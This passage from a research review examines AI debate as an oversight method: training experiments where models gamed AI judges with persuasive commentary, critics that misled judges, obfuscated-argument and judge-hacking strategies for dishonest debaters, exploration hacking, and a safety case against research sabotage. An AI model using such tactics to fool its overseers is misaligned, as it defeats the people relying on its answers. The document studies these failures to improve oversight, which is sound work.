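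- In the baseline, the model solves a problem and the judge decides whether its final answer is correct.
- In debate, a second copy of the model criticises the solution before the judge decides. The judge votes eight times, and the two sides share the reward. If six votes favour the solution, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A single model learns both roles.
- In the third kind, software compares the final answer with the correct one. This gives a rough upper limit for training with a judge.

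| Source of the reward | Training runs | Best accuracy | Accuracy later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% | Stays near its best |
| Answer checker | 1 | 77.3% | Levels off |

The 45% performance gap recovered, discussed earlier, was calculated from these best accuracies. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's best accuracy was really higher than the baseline's. They acknowledge that this estimate is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The 45% is also imprecise because the upper limit comes from a single run.

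The difference later in training may matter more. In the baseline, the reward kept rising after accuracy had started to fall. A company training on questions without known answers would see only the reward, so it would not know when to stop. With debate, training for too long reduced accuracy only slightly. The Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct answers also stayed higher than in the baseline.

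In the baseline, the model learned to add commentary that influenced the judge without improving the mathematics. Partway through training, almost every solution contained such commentary. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the model did not develop the same tricks, although it still skipped steps and occasionally claimed that a problem was flawed.

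These tricks carried over to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data, the model trained with the answer checker did much worse on new problems than on its training problems. The model trained with the judge showed a much smaller gap in reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the same exploit may work on any problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, rewarding an exploit on a few training problems could change a model's behaviour on many others.

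The researchers also tried two simpler ways to help the judge. Asking the model for solutions in short numbered steps lowered the best accuracy and eventually led to worse hacking. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one made the model hack faster than the baseline, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. Comparison without criticism did not help here, although in the story experiments most of debate's benefit appeared once the judge could compare two cases.

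Kenton and colleagues had to reduce the learning rate to a quarter to keep debate training stable, and only about half of each batch improved the proposer's solutions. The model therefore took longer to reach its best accuracy.

### Word limits for the critic

The critic received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was wrong. Early in training it often admitted that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did. Kenton and colleagues instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious mistakes, but by the end of training it behaved just like one told to make the strongest case against every solution.

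Kenton and colleagues do not necessarily consider a misleading critic a failure. In a post about the research, they compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible regardless of guilt. After training, they keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so in their view a misleading critic is acceptable if it makes the proposer's answers more accurate.

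The critic can also mislead the judge so often that training stops working. It sees the solution before writing, so it can adapt its attack, while the proposer has to prepare for any possible objection. Training failed this way in the early runs, which had no word limits, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward when it exceeded them, but did not limit its private reasoning. Accuracy was similar with all three limits, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

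The limits cut explanations short and did not stop all the exploitation. Some critiques still relied on emphatic formatting and exaggerated claims. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

To see whether the critic could do better, the researchers trained it separately using the correct answers. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. The critic could therefore recognise many errors but had trouble getting the judge to accept them. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear training signal, or too reluctant to change its verdict.

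### A rebuttal for a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weakened judge. They turned off its step-by-step reasoning and limited its responses to fewer than 50 words, so it could rarely solve a problem alone. Without a critic, the proposer learned to exploit this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's performance, and adding a rebuttal from the proposer slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the proposer was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a critic.

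The rebuttal gave no advantage with the normal judge. Earlier experiments with models not trained to debate also found little benefit from extra rounds, so rebuttals may matter mainly when a weak judge provides the training reward. It is less clear how the rebuttal helped. The critic often made false claims about the solution, and the proposer answered with more emphatic language, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than without the rebuttal.

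In another test, Kenton and colleagues instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction both with and without a critic, and accuracy eventually reached about the same peak as in the ordinary runs. With the normal judge, debate again kept the verdicts reliable for longer. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. A model can learn to ignore a line in its prompt if following it lowers its reward, but a goal acquired in earlier training might be harder to remove.

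### Why another team saw more judge exploitation

Another team published a similar experiment in 2026 with a less reassuring result. It trained Alibaba's Qwen3-30B on competition problems from the MATH dataset, with Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. Training with debate made the proposer more accurate than training with the judge alone, but less accurate than training with an answer checker. In the four-turn version, however, the judge became much worse after the first 50 training steps because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

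The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh language, sometimes waiting until its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Correct solutions usually lost, but they still had a better chance than wrong ones, which is probably why the proposer kept improving, as with the harsh judge in the earlier example. When the team used a copy of the debaters' own model as judge, the critic took longer to exploit it. That judge was nearly perfect at the start, and the different kinds of training gave similar results.

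Kenton and colleagues think the main difference is that the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge solutions to them well. The other team had to limit the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, and they updated the whole model in training.

The other team blames the rules of its debates, under which the critic benefits only when the judge rejects a solution and always speaks last. This cannot be the whole explanation, because both rules also applied to the Gemini debates without a rebuttal, where the judge held up much better.

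Word limits probably explain much of the difference. The Qwen critic could write several times as much per turn as the Gemini critic could under its 150-word limit. Without a limit, the Gemini critic also overwhelmed the judge. The judge's strength matters too, since false criticism easily swayed Kenton and colleagues' handicapped judge.

The results of the two experiments are therefore more similar than their summaries suggest. In both, the proposer became more accurate with a critic than with a weak judge alone, and the critic learned to exploit the judge when it had enough room. Kenton and colleagues emphasise that debate reduced the proposer's reward hacking, while the other team emphasises the critic's own reward hacking. The Qwen results are also more tentative, because they come from one random seed and the team spent more effort improving the prompts for debate than for the baseline.

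Changing the rules may not be a simple fix. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou trained language models in a different protocol, prover–estimator debate. They report that the incentives still went wrong, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the protocol's theory.

### Does the critic need training too?

Arcadia Alignment's results suggest that an ordinary critic may be enough. But Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. In their preliminary runs with critics that did not change during training, the proposer did no better than in the baseline, or did worse.

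Both findings could be right. A proposer choosing among 50 solutions may never come across a way to fool an ordinary critic, but one that trains on thousands of problems probably will. But Kenton and colleagues give few details of these runs, so other differences between the critics may explain the result. Researchers could test this by training one proposer against a fixed critic and another against a critic that keeps learning, keeping the model, judge and word limit the same.

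It would also help to compare debate with a judge who solves each problem before looking at the proposed answer. In the experiment with school maths problems, the judge accepted 72% of wrong answers without this step and about 1% with it. Kenton and colleagues' normal judge could solve two thirds of its problems, so solving them first might have prevented some of the hacking, even without a critic. This method would be much less useful with their handicapped judge or any judge who cannot solve the problems.

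## What does it mean when a wrong answer wins?

In a debate between two copies of a model, every wrong verdict is a win for the side defending the wrong answer. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the story debates with 76% accuracy, the wrong answer won the other 24%. This figure doesn't show whether the judge started with the wrong answer and kept it, or started with the right one and switched because of the debate.

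Suppose a judge answers 100 questions alone and gets 50 right, then answers them again with a debate on each:

| | Right after the debate | Wrong after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong alone | 36 | 14 |

The debates correct 36 of the judge's 50 initial errors and spoil 10 of its 50 right verdicts, so accuracy rises from 50% to 76%. Of the 24 verdicts that are wrong after the debate, 14 are old errors and 10 are new. To fix old errors, the correct side usually needs a stronger case, such as one with better quotes. For new errors, the experimenter has to find out what the wrong side wrote that persuaded the judge, then forbid it or train the judge to resist it. In Rahman and colleagues' debates about COVID-19, about two thirds of the wrong verdicts were old errors.

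The distinction matters less if the judge was initially guessing. A judge who knows nothing about a story gets about half the questions right by luck. If a debate then leads to the right answer 76% of the time, whatever the first guess was, it will seem to correct 38 errors and spoil 12 right verdicts in every 100 questions. These numbers are close to those in the table above, although the judge had no beliefs to correct or spoil. With an AI judge, an experimenter can check for guessing by asking each question several times without a debate. If the judge gives the same wrong answer nearly every time, the answer is a real error, not a guess.

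### Finding the cause

To find out why the wrong side won, an experimenter can repeat the 24 debates with one thing changed:

| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| The correct side argued badly | Have a stronger debater argue for the correct answer against the same opponent |
| The judge is biased or guessing | Show the judge the same transcript again, swap the order of the answers, or use a different judge |
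| The judge lacked evidence | Show the judge the relevant passage or the whole source |
| The answer key is wrong | Have experts answer the question without seeing the key |
| The rules favour the wrong side | Change one rule and repeat all 100 debates |

Some of the 24 verdicts will come out right the second time even if nothing changes, because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next. The experimenter also has to repeat the debates unchanged. If seven verdicts come out right without a change and 15 with a stronger debater, the stronger debater probably accounts for about eight of the 15.

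If the correct side never quoted a decisive passage from the story, using a stronger debater and showing the judge the passage may each correct the verdict. If only showing the passage works, the debaters may not have been able to present the evidence in a form the judge could use.

Self-play gives both sides the same general ability, but one copy can still argue poorly on a particular question. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, point out that when debaters differ in ability, the better one may win from the worse side. They add that a losing debater might complicate the debate on purpose so that the result depends more on luck, as Go players sometimes do. They suggest studying unequal debaters by running the same debating program with different amounts of computation. Giving extra computation only to the correct side would show how many wrong answers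 win because the right answer was argued poorly.

Biases are harder to test for in people because they remember debates they have already judged. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studied arguments designed to exploit such biases and invited judges to explain their verdicts. The researchers classified each explanation by what main reason the judge gave, whether the judge had noticed an argument aimed at a bias, how the judge understood the task and whether the judge expressed doubt. Only the main reason was associated with accuracy. Judges who relied on physical evidence tended to be right more often, but noticing a manipulative argument had no clear connection with accuracy. This is weak evidence, because there were few explanations of each kind and some stories were harder than others.

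### Reading the failed debates

Researchers have mostly looked for causes by reading transcripts. The 24 failed debates that Kenton and colleagues read, all judged by their strongest model, divide as follows:

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Logic task | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| The judge made a logical error | 11 | 1 |
| The question was ambiguous | 0 | 6 |
| The correct side argued badly | 1 | 2 |
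| The judge overlooked part of the question | 0 | 2 |
| The judge needed outside information | 0 | 1 |

In the logic task, the correct side had often already found the flaw, so a better debater would have made little difference, though a better judge might have helped. The six ambiguous questions provide little evidence about either the debaters or the judges.

Khan and colleagues found almost the opposite in the story debates, where the most common problem was that the correct side chose its quotes poorly. The obvious remedy there is a debater that searches the story better.

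In consultancies, missing evidence is harder to blame on a lack of skill, because an adviser defending the wrong answer has good reason to withhold evidence. Michael and colleagues traced many of the judges' errors to evidence that never came up, as when the adviser in the Pashkov case left out the planted invoice. They compare this to a legal investigation that misses important facts because it gives too little attention to one side's account.

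These explanations depend on hindsight. Someone who has the story and knows the right answer can usually find a better quote than the debater did, but only repeating the debate with that quote could show whether the judge would have changed their mind.

### Rules that help the wrong side

The rules of a debate can also give the wrong side an advantage. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes trials at OpenAI in which people debated questions, many about physics, before human judges. Dishonest debaters kept finding ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules in response.

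Some debaters avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case. The researchers then required each side to state a set of claims that the other could object to, and they limited the next round to one claim and the objection to it. But this rule allowed a dishonest debater to make only true claims that together suggested something false, so the opponent had no false claim to attack. The researchers then let debaters also argue about which answer the claims supported.

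Debaters also used ambiguous wording, saying something vague early on and later choosing whichever meaning was more convenient. To stop this in debates between models, Barnes and Christiano proposed saving a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can question the copy later, and the copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute. If the debater hadn't settled on a meaning, the answers will probably be inconsistent.

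Picking a winner can also reward exaggeration. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano proposed scoring each debater by the logarithm of the probability they gave to that outcome. The honest debater's expected score is then 0.98 × ln 0.98 + 0.02 × ln 0.02, or about −0.10, which is higher than the dishonest debater's score of about −0.18.

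A strict rule against lying can also backfire. Under the 2018 proposal, a debater should lose if the opponent exposes a lie. Michael and colleagues gave their judges different instructions because their debaters were imperfect. An honest debater might make a mistake, or a dishonest one might persuade the judge that the honest one had lied. They expect punishing exposed lies to become more useful as debaters improve.

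The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, cites the OpenAI trials as a reason to test new protocols with people when models cannot yet carry them out.

### When the wrong side does not really argue

A low win rate for the wrong side can also be misleading, because models trained to be honest sometimes concede when an experimenter assigns them a false answer.

Suppose the wrong side concedes in 30 of 100 debates, and the judge gets all of these right. In the other 70, the judge is right 46 times. Overall accuracy is 76%, so the wrong side wins 24% of all debates. But it wins 34% of the debates it argues (24 of 70).

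Even the 34% figure may differ from a determined liar's success rate, because models are probably most likely to concede when the wrong answer is obviously wrong, and the 70 remaining questions may therefore be harder than average. It is best to report both figures and the number of concessions.

Some concessions are hard to notice. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* warns that two debaters trained to be truthful may drift towards the same position in different words. For example, a debater told to argue that supersonic airliners never went into service might redefine "service" until its claim was nearly true. To prevent this, the researchers required each debater to keep its arguments consistent with the general view behind its statement. An experimenter could also check for hidden concessions by showing someone only the wrong side's arguments and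 asking which answer those arguments support.

### Errors that neither side can find

A wrong answer can also win against a skilled honest debater who knows it is wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The dishonest debater presents a long argument that contains an error somewhere, but neither debater knows where. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

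Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge. Mathematicians can prove that it is the product of smaller numbers, although nobody knew the factors when Barnes and Christiano wrote. A dishonest debater claims that it has no smaller factors, then picks some number *X* and argues that no factor is less than *X* and no factor is greater than *X*. At least one of these two claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors.

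In the 2018 example about counting primes, the opponent could count the primes in each half of the range and point to the wrong total. Here the opponent has to guess which half contains a factor. If the debaters keep splitting the range, they will almost always end at a small range that contains no factor. The judge checks that range and finds no reason to reject the argument.

Checking steps at random works only if there are many errors. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong, a judge who checks 20 has a 2% chance of finding the error. If 100 steps are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is about 88%. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument if it is short enough to search, or if only a large number of errors could make its conclusion false.

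A judge who rejected every long argument would also reject some true conclusions. The honest debater's proof about RSA-2048 has steps too, and the dishonest debater can claim that one of them is wrong without saying which. Barnes and Christiano admit that the example is unrealistic, because the honest debater could explain that errors in its proof would be much easier to find than the factors of a huge number. But they could construct arguments with hard-to-detect errors for every physics question they studied, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string.

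They also give a general method. The dishonest debater looks for relevant claims that an honest debater might plausibly make. Each claim would probably be true if the dishonest debater's answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if that answer is wrong. After several such claims, some are probably false, and the claims together can support the wrong answer. The debater doesn't need to know which ones are false.

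Honest arguments about the same physics questions were also long. Two had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. The debaters' probabilities for the individual claims were so close that the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

Writing out the whole argument isn't practical. A model may reach an answer quickly using concepts that people don't have. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument in steps a person can check may then be far too long for the model to write. This is why the debaters explore only part of the argument.

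The problem also weakens the mathematical case for debate. The 2018 result covered every problem in PSPACE but assumed perfect players. Barnes and Christiano think that debaters limited to polynomial computation can establish only claims in a class called MA. These are claims with a written proof that a judge can check quickly using random choices. Researchers believe MA is much smaller than PSPACE.

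### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the opponent doesn't have to find the error. One debater, the prover, divides the question into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each claim is true. The prover then picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low. The prover divides that claim in turn, and the debate continues.

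A simplified example shows why this helps. Suppose an argument depends on 1,000 steps all being right, and the estimator gives each step a 99.9% chance of being right. If errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, which is too low to accept the conclusion. To win, the prover has to show that some of these estimates are too low. If the prover doesn't know where the errors are either, it knows no better than the estimator which estimates to challenge.

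However, if the estimate for each step had been 99.99%, the chance that every step is correct would be about 90%. Few judges could tell 99.9% from 99.99%, yet whether they should accept the conclusion depends on this difference. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that arguments are stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. According to Holland and colleagues' summary of the result, an honest debater can win under this assumption with about as much computation as a dishonest opponent.

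Prover-estimator debate needs the stability assumption to be useful, but not to be safe. Without it, an honest prover may fail to establish a true conclusion, but a dishonest prover still shouldn't be able to establish a false one. The method therefore doesn't solve the whole problem, because the judge still can't accept a true answer if the only argument for it is long and one mistake anywhere would ruin it.

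The result also applies to idealised debaters who play well. In Guan and Hou's experiments, language models trained in this protocol still had the wrong incentives, which suggests that the theory may be hard to put into practice.

### Errors a debater can predict

Even if the debaters find the exact step they disagree about, the judge can get that step wrong. *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate*, from UK AISI, lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate conditions for debate to work.

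Asking the same judge again can cancel random errors, but not systematic ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) as showing that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. In recursive debate, the debaters keep dividing a question until they reach one that the judge can answer, which gives them some control over what the judge has to decide.

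Suppose there are 10,000 questions on which a debate could end, and the judge answers 99% of them correctly. If the dishonest debater can steer the debate to one of the 100 that the judge always gets wrong, the dishonest debater wins despite the judge's 99% accuracy. Kovařík and Carey describe this as finding a bug in the judge. They also mention threats and bribes, which could work if the judge believed them, even if the debater couldn't carry them out. Trained critics have already learned to exploit AI judges in less dramatic ways.

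UK AISI's *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight* proposes a way to allow for unknown errors by the judge. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. Bob may change the judge's answers to a small share of questions however he likes. Alice can win only if her argument still works whichever answers he changes. If the judge is wrong on no more than this share of questions, those errors can't let her win with a false statement.

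A judge's error rate depends on which questions are counted. A judge may be wrong on 1% of the questions people normally ask and on most of the unusual ones that trained debaters choose, because the unusual questions may make up no more than 1% of the normal ones. UK AISI points out that researchers can observe which questions trained debaters reach, but may not know the distribution of questions people normally ask.

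A commenter raised the opposite problem, that the rule may make true statements impossible to defend. Any one argument depends on only a tiny fraction of the questions a judge could answer, so Bob could stay within his limit and still replace every answer that matters to Alice. Someone replied by suggesting raising ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lowering it slightly. This sets the limit by what is practical and doesn't guarantee that it is high enough to be safe.

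Voudouris and colleagues propose replacing the single judge with a jury. If 11 judges are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, a majority vote is right about 92% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time on some kind of question, the majority is right about 25% of the time, which is worse than one judge. And if all 11 make the same errors, the vote is no better than one judge. A jury therefore helps with systematic errors only if its members make different systematic errors.

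The jury experiments described earlier partly support this, since discussion helped only the mixed panels, and larger panels of one model kept their shared errors. But the researchers assigned the statements that those debaters argued for, so the experiments didn't test the worst case, in which debaters search for claims that would fool a particular jury. Voudouris and colleagues consider this case crucial.

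### Does lying pay?

The important quantity for training is how much better a debater does by telling the truth than by lying. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring this directly with the agent score difference, which compares, on a logarithmic scale, how strongly the judge believes a truthful AI and a lying one. The score is positive if debaters do better by telling the truth, negative if they do better by lying, and zero if it makes no difference.

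Two consultancies with the same judge accuracy can reward honesty differently:

| | Probability given to a truthful adviser's answer | Probability given to a false adviser's answer | Accuracy with an even split | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting judge | 0.9 | 0.7 | 60% | 0.25 |
| Suspicious judge | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.69 |

The accuracy column assumes that the judge accepts answers at these rates. Telling the truth raises the adviser's chance of success by 0.2 with either judge. This doubles its chance with the suspicious judge but increases it by less than a third with the trusting one. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference.

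Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on school maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and a calculator that only some of the stronger models could use. Debate gave the largest reward for honesty. Consultancy gave a smaller one than a judge working alone, who rewards a model for agreeing with what the judge already believes. When the judge read one argument and couldn't question the adviser, the reward was about the same as with no argument. Sudhir and colleagues suspect that talking to the adviser made the judge easier to manipulate. However, GPT-4o-mini is a weak judge, and in other experiments, judges who asked questions did as well as judges who only read.

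Average judge accuracy also doesn't show whether a debater could do better by lying on some questions. Suppose the wrong side wins 24% of debates. If it has a 24% chance of winning on every question, a debater free to choose its answer does best by always choosing the right one. If it always wins on the same 24% of questions and never on the others, a debater who can recognise those questions does best by lying on them. Judge accuracy is 76% in both cases. The average agent score difference is also the same in both cases, at least in the squared-error version that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used for their results. To tell the cases apart, experimenters would have to run each debate several times and count how often the wrong side wins on each question.

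## Can a score on known answers be trusted where no answer is known?

Proponents of debate want to use it on questions whose answers nobody knows, such as which molecule to test as a drug. They argue that since judges picked the right side on questions with known answers, judges will probably pick it on other questions too. Experiments can measure how accurate judges are when the answers are known. This inference holds only if the new questions resemble the old ones in whatever made the judges accurate, and nobody can check the new verdicts without the missing answers.

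### Sandwiching

This inference relies on a test design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The name refers to the model's position between the non-experts who use it, who know less than it does, and the experts, who are more reliable than it is and only score the results at the end. Bowman and colleagues followed this design in the 2022 experiment that Recchia's team reexamined.

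The story debates have the same structure, with the judge at the bottom, the debaters in the middle, and the readers who agreed on the official answer at the top. This lets researchers practice supervising a superhuman model before anyone has built one.

Sandwiching experiments can only score questions that someone can answer reliably without debate. Several of the story experiments kept only questions that every reader without a time limit answered correctly. This selection excludes the questions that matter most, the ones nobody can answer reliably without debate.

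### What has to carry over

In most of the tests, half the answers were wrong by design. In real use nobody knows what share of answers are wrong, and it probably rises as questions get harder. That share affects both the judge's accuracy and how much anyone should trust an answer the judge accepts. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If half the answers are right, 75% of the accepted ones are right. If only a fifth are right, that falls to 43%, although the judge is no worse at the task.

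The tests also guarantee that one of the candidate answers is correct. Bowman describes a debate set-up in which the human judge answers a two-choice question. By contrast, one task in UK AISI's safety case sketch is to work out how a piece of AI software should store information it will need again. There may be several good answers, or both debaters may defend bad ones. A judge who has to pick a winner will still pick one, and the verdict will look the same as it would if only one answer were correct.

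Asking whether a single answer is true avoids the forced choice, but the answer still has to be true or false. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* excludes statements without a definite truth value from its theory.

A third difference is in the debaters' motives. In the tests, a model defends a wrong answer because it was instructed to. A model with goals of its own might argue properly on anything that looks like a test and deceive the judge elsewhere. The two debaters might also cooperate. If both were trying to make the judge believe the wrong answer, the one assigned to the correct answer could leave out the decisive point. Debate relies on each side trying to win, and a high score on test questions can't show that both sides will still do so on other questions.

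A judge of a story debate can rely on software to confirm that a quote is genuine. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a method that might replace this check. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks one of the schedule's 50 requirements at random. If there is a conflict, the check has at least a 2% chance of finding it, whatever the model says, and further checks raise that chance.

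This guarantee comes from the structure of the task, so it doesn't depend on past accuracy. Methods that use labelled examples to decide how much to trust a judge do depend on it, and they work only as well as those examples match the new cases. But someone has to justify the 2% for each kind of task and estimate how often the person makes a mistake while checking. This is easy for a schedule, but it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for a proposed drug.

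### A wider gap between judge and debaters

The gap in ability is the condition most certain to change, because debate is meant for models stronger than any researchers have tested. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what happens as the gap grows.

The researchers ran three-round debates with 13 models, from a small Llama model to ChatGPT-4o, using 20 questions from each of four datasets. They measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They calculated separate ratings for how well each model judged and how well it debated.

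On three of the datasets, including QuALITY, generally stronger models were better judges, but their debates were no harder to judge. On the fourth, a set of yes-or-no questions, neither judge nor debater ratings changed much with general ability. Engels and colleagues expected that stronger debaters would not make judging harder, since the two sides work against each other. They find this result promising because it suggests that a good judge could stay reliable even with extremely persuasive debaters.

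Engels and colleagues' forecast for a large gap is less encouraging. It concerns nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages that each work 90% of the time all succeed only 73% of the time. The team calculated the best number of stages for a total gap of 400 rating points, at which people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

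| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, finding a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI's escape in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

The estimate for debate is less than two points above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. It is far higher than the estimates for the other games, but random play almost never wins those. The calculation included the option of a single stage, so one debate across the whole gap would do no better.

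The estimate is uncertain. The strongest and weakest models were only 274 points apart, so a 400-point gap is larger than any Engels and colleagues observed. They extended straight lines fitted to a few questions, and they never ran the nested process. They also note that their models deceived only because a prompt told them to, and that advanced debaters might work together against the judge. The study's specific numbers are less well supported than the general conclusion that accuracy at one gap can't be assumed to hold at another.

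### What can be watched without an answer key

Someone using debate on open questions can still record how the judge behaves. These records don't measure accuracy, but some can reveal a problem.

Win rates measure how persuasive debaters are. In the training experiments with Gemini models, the judge's approval kept rising after the proposer had started to get worse. If a judge accepts 95% of a model's answers, the model may be right that often, or the judge may no longer be telling good answers from bad ones.

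Swapping the order of the answers is more informative because it puts an upper limit on accuracy. If exactly one candidate answer is correct and a judge reverses a verdict after the swap, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong. If this happens on 20% of questions, the judge is wrong on at least half of those verdicts, so accuracy over both orders cannot exceed 90%. This limit can be calculated without knowing which answers are correct. The swap gives no useful lower limit, because a judge who never reverses a verdict might be right every time or fall for the same misleading argument in both orders.

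If a judge were well calibrated, researchers could estimate accuracy without knowing the answers, because the judge's average confidence would equal its expected accuracy. But they can only establish calibration on questions with known answers, and it may not carry over to other questions. Even in the story debates, human judges were overconfident when they felt surest. A drop in confidence on new questions would be a useful warning that they differ from the test questions, but steady confidence would be much weaker evidence that the judge was still accurate, particularly if the debaters had trained to make judges confident.

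Another possible signal is whether an answer survives questioning. In simulations for *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, one model challenged another's answers to difficult exam questions. Answers that the challenger accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. Checking whether the signal works for a given pair would require questions with known answers.

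UK AISI suggests checking whether human verdicts seem roughly reasonable and whether they show known biases. This is worth doing, but UK AISI acknowledges that people may have biases nobody has identified.

### A check before use

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes a more specific check, based on its finding about when critics help. Before relying on debate, a developer would ask whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims.

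A developer can read transcripts on any subject to see whether the judge does its own checking, but needs an answer key to find out whether the critic beats the judge. For a subject without an answer key, such as the design of scientific experiments, the closest substitute is a related subject that has one, perhaps programming. The developer then has to assume that a critic that finds bugs will also find flaws in an experiment, which is a smaller version of the original inference from known answers to unknown ones.

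The paper calls transfer to subjects without known answers a hypothesis, and says the check does not apply straightforwardly to debates in which two debaters defend assigned answers. A pass does not guarantee that a critic will help where no answer is known, but if the critic can't beat the judge on questions with known answers, there is little reason to expect it to help on questions without them.

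 If a critic can't beat the judge on questions with answers, there is little reason to expect it to help on questions without them.

### What an accuracy test adds to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. UK AISI's 2025 sketch outlines such an argument for a system trained by debate, which shows how much of the argument an accuracy test could support. The imagined system does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The system works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours and sends back a research paper, and then the company resets the datacentre.

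| Claim in the sketch | Main evidence needed | Can scored debates support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought both debaters close to their best play | Signs that training has settled and that neither debater is holding back | No |
| When both play their best, the system is rarely wrong | A proof about the protocol, and reliable judges | Partly |
| The error rate stays low during use | Continued training on new work, correctly set up | No |
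| Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm | Analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take | No |

Scored debates provide evidence about one part of the second claim, that people judge well enough. Researchers could compare human verdicts with known answers in a subject like mathematics. UK AISI warns that the results may not generalise to subjects where nobody can verify the answers, and that nobody knows how much error would be acceptable.

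UK AISI expects random errors to cancel out over training and is concerned only with systematic ones, so average accuracy isn't quite the right measure here either. The sketch also has an AI model imitate the human judges, which requires separate evidence that the imitation is accurate.

The rest of the second claim depends on theory. The sketch describes an enormous debate that includes every argument and counterargument. This debate would be too large to run, so a proof has to show that a short debate gives nearly the same result. Even the enormous debate might miss some truths. An experienced researcher may know that a project is promising without being able to defend that judgment step by step, and a high score on questions about stories doesn't show whether debate works in such cases.

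For the first claim, the main worry is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training doesn't reinforce that strategy. A debater might never use certain good counterarguments. An accuracy test scores the arguments a model makes and can't show which ones it withheld. One idea in the sketch is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't withholding arguments. UK AISI lists several ideas like this but describes the lack of a dependable method as a major gap.

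The last two claims limit where the argument applies. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in a run and at most 0.5% of them are bad. That allows about five bad actions on average, which is little threat if sabotage takes 50 bad actions and separate runs can't coordinate. If a single action could cause a disaster, the same error rate would be far too high. A judge's score also doesn't measure this error rate, which describes the trained system's behaviour. UK AISI concludes that the overall argument is "not strong with current techniques".

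*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment researchers tend to write safety cases as justifications once a system exists, whereas industries with long experience of safety cases use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. By that standard, researchers would need to repeat a pre-release debate test as the models and the questions changed. The continued training in UK AISI's sketch partly meets this standard, but it relies on the same judges.

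### Irving and Yudkowsky

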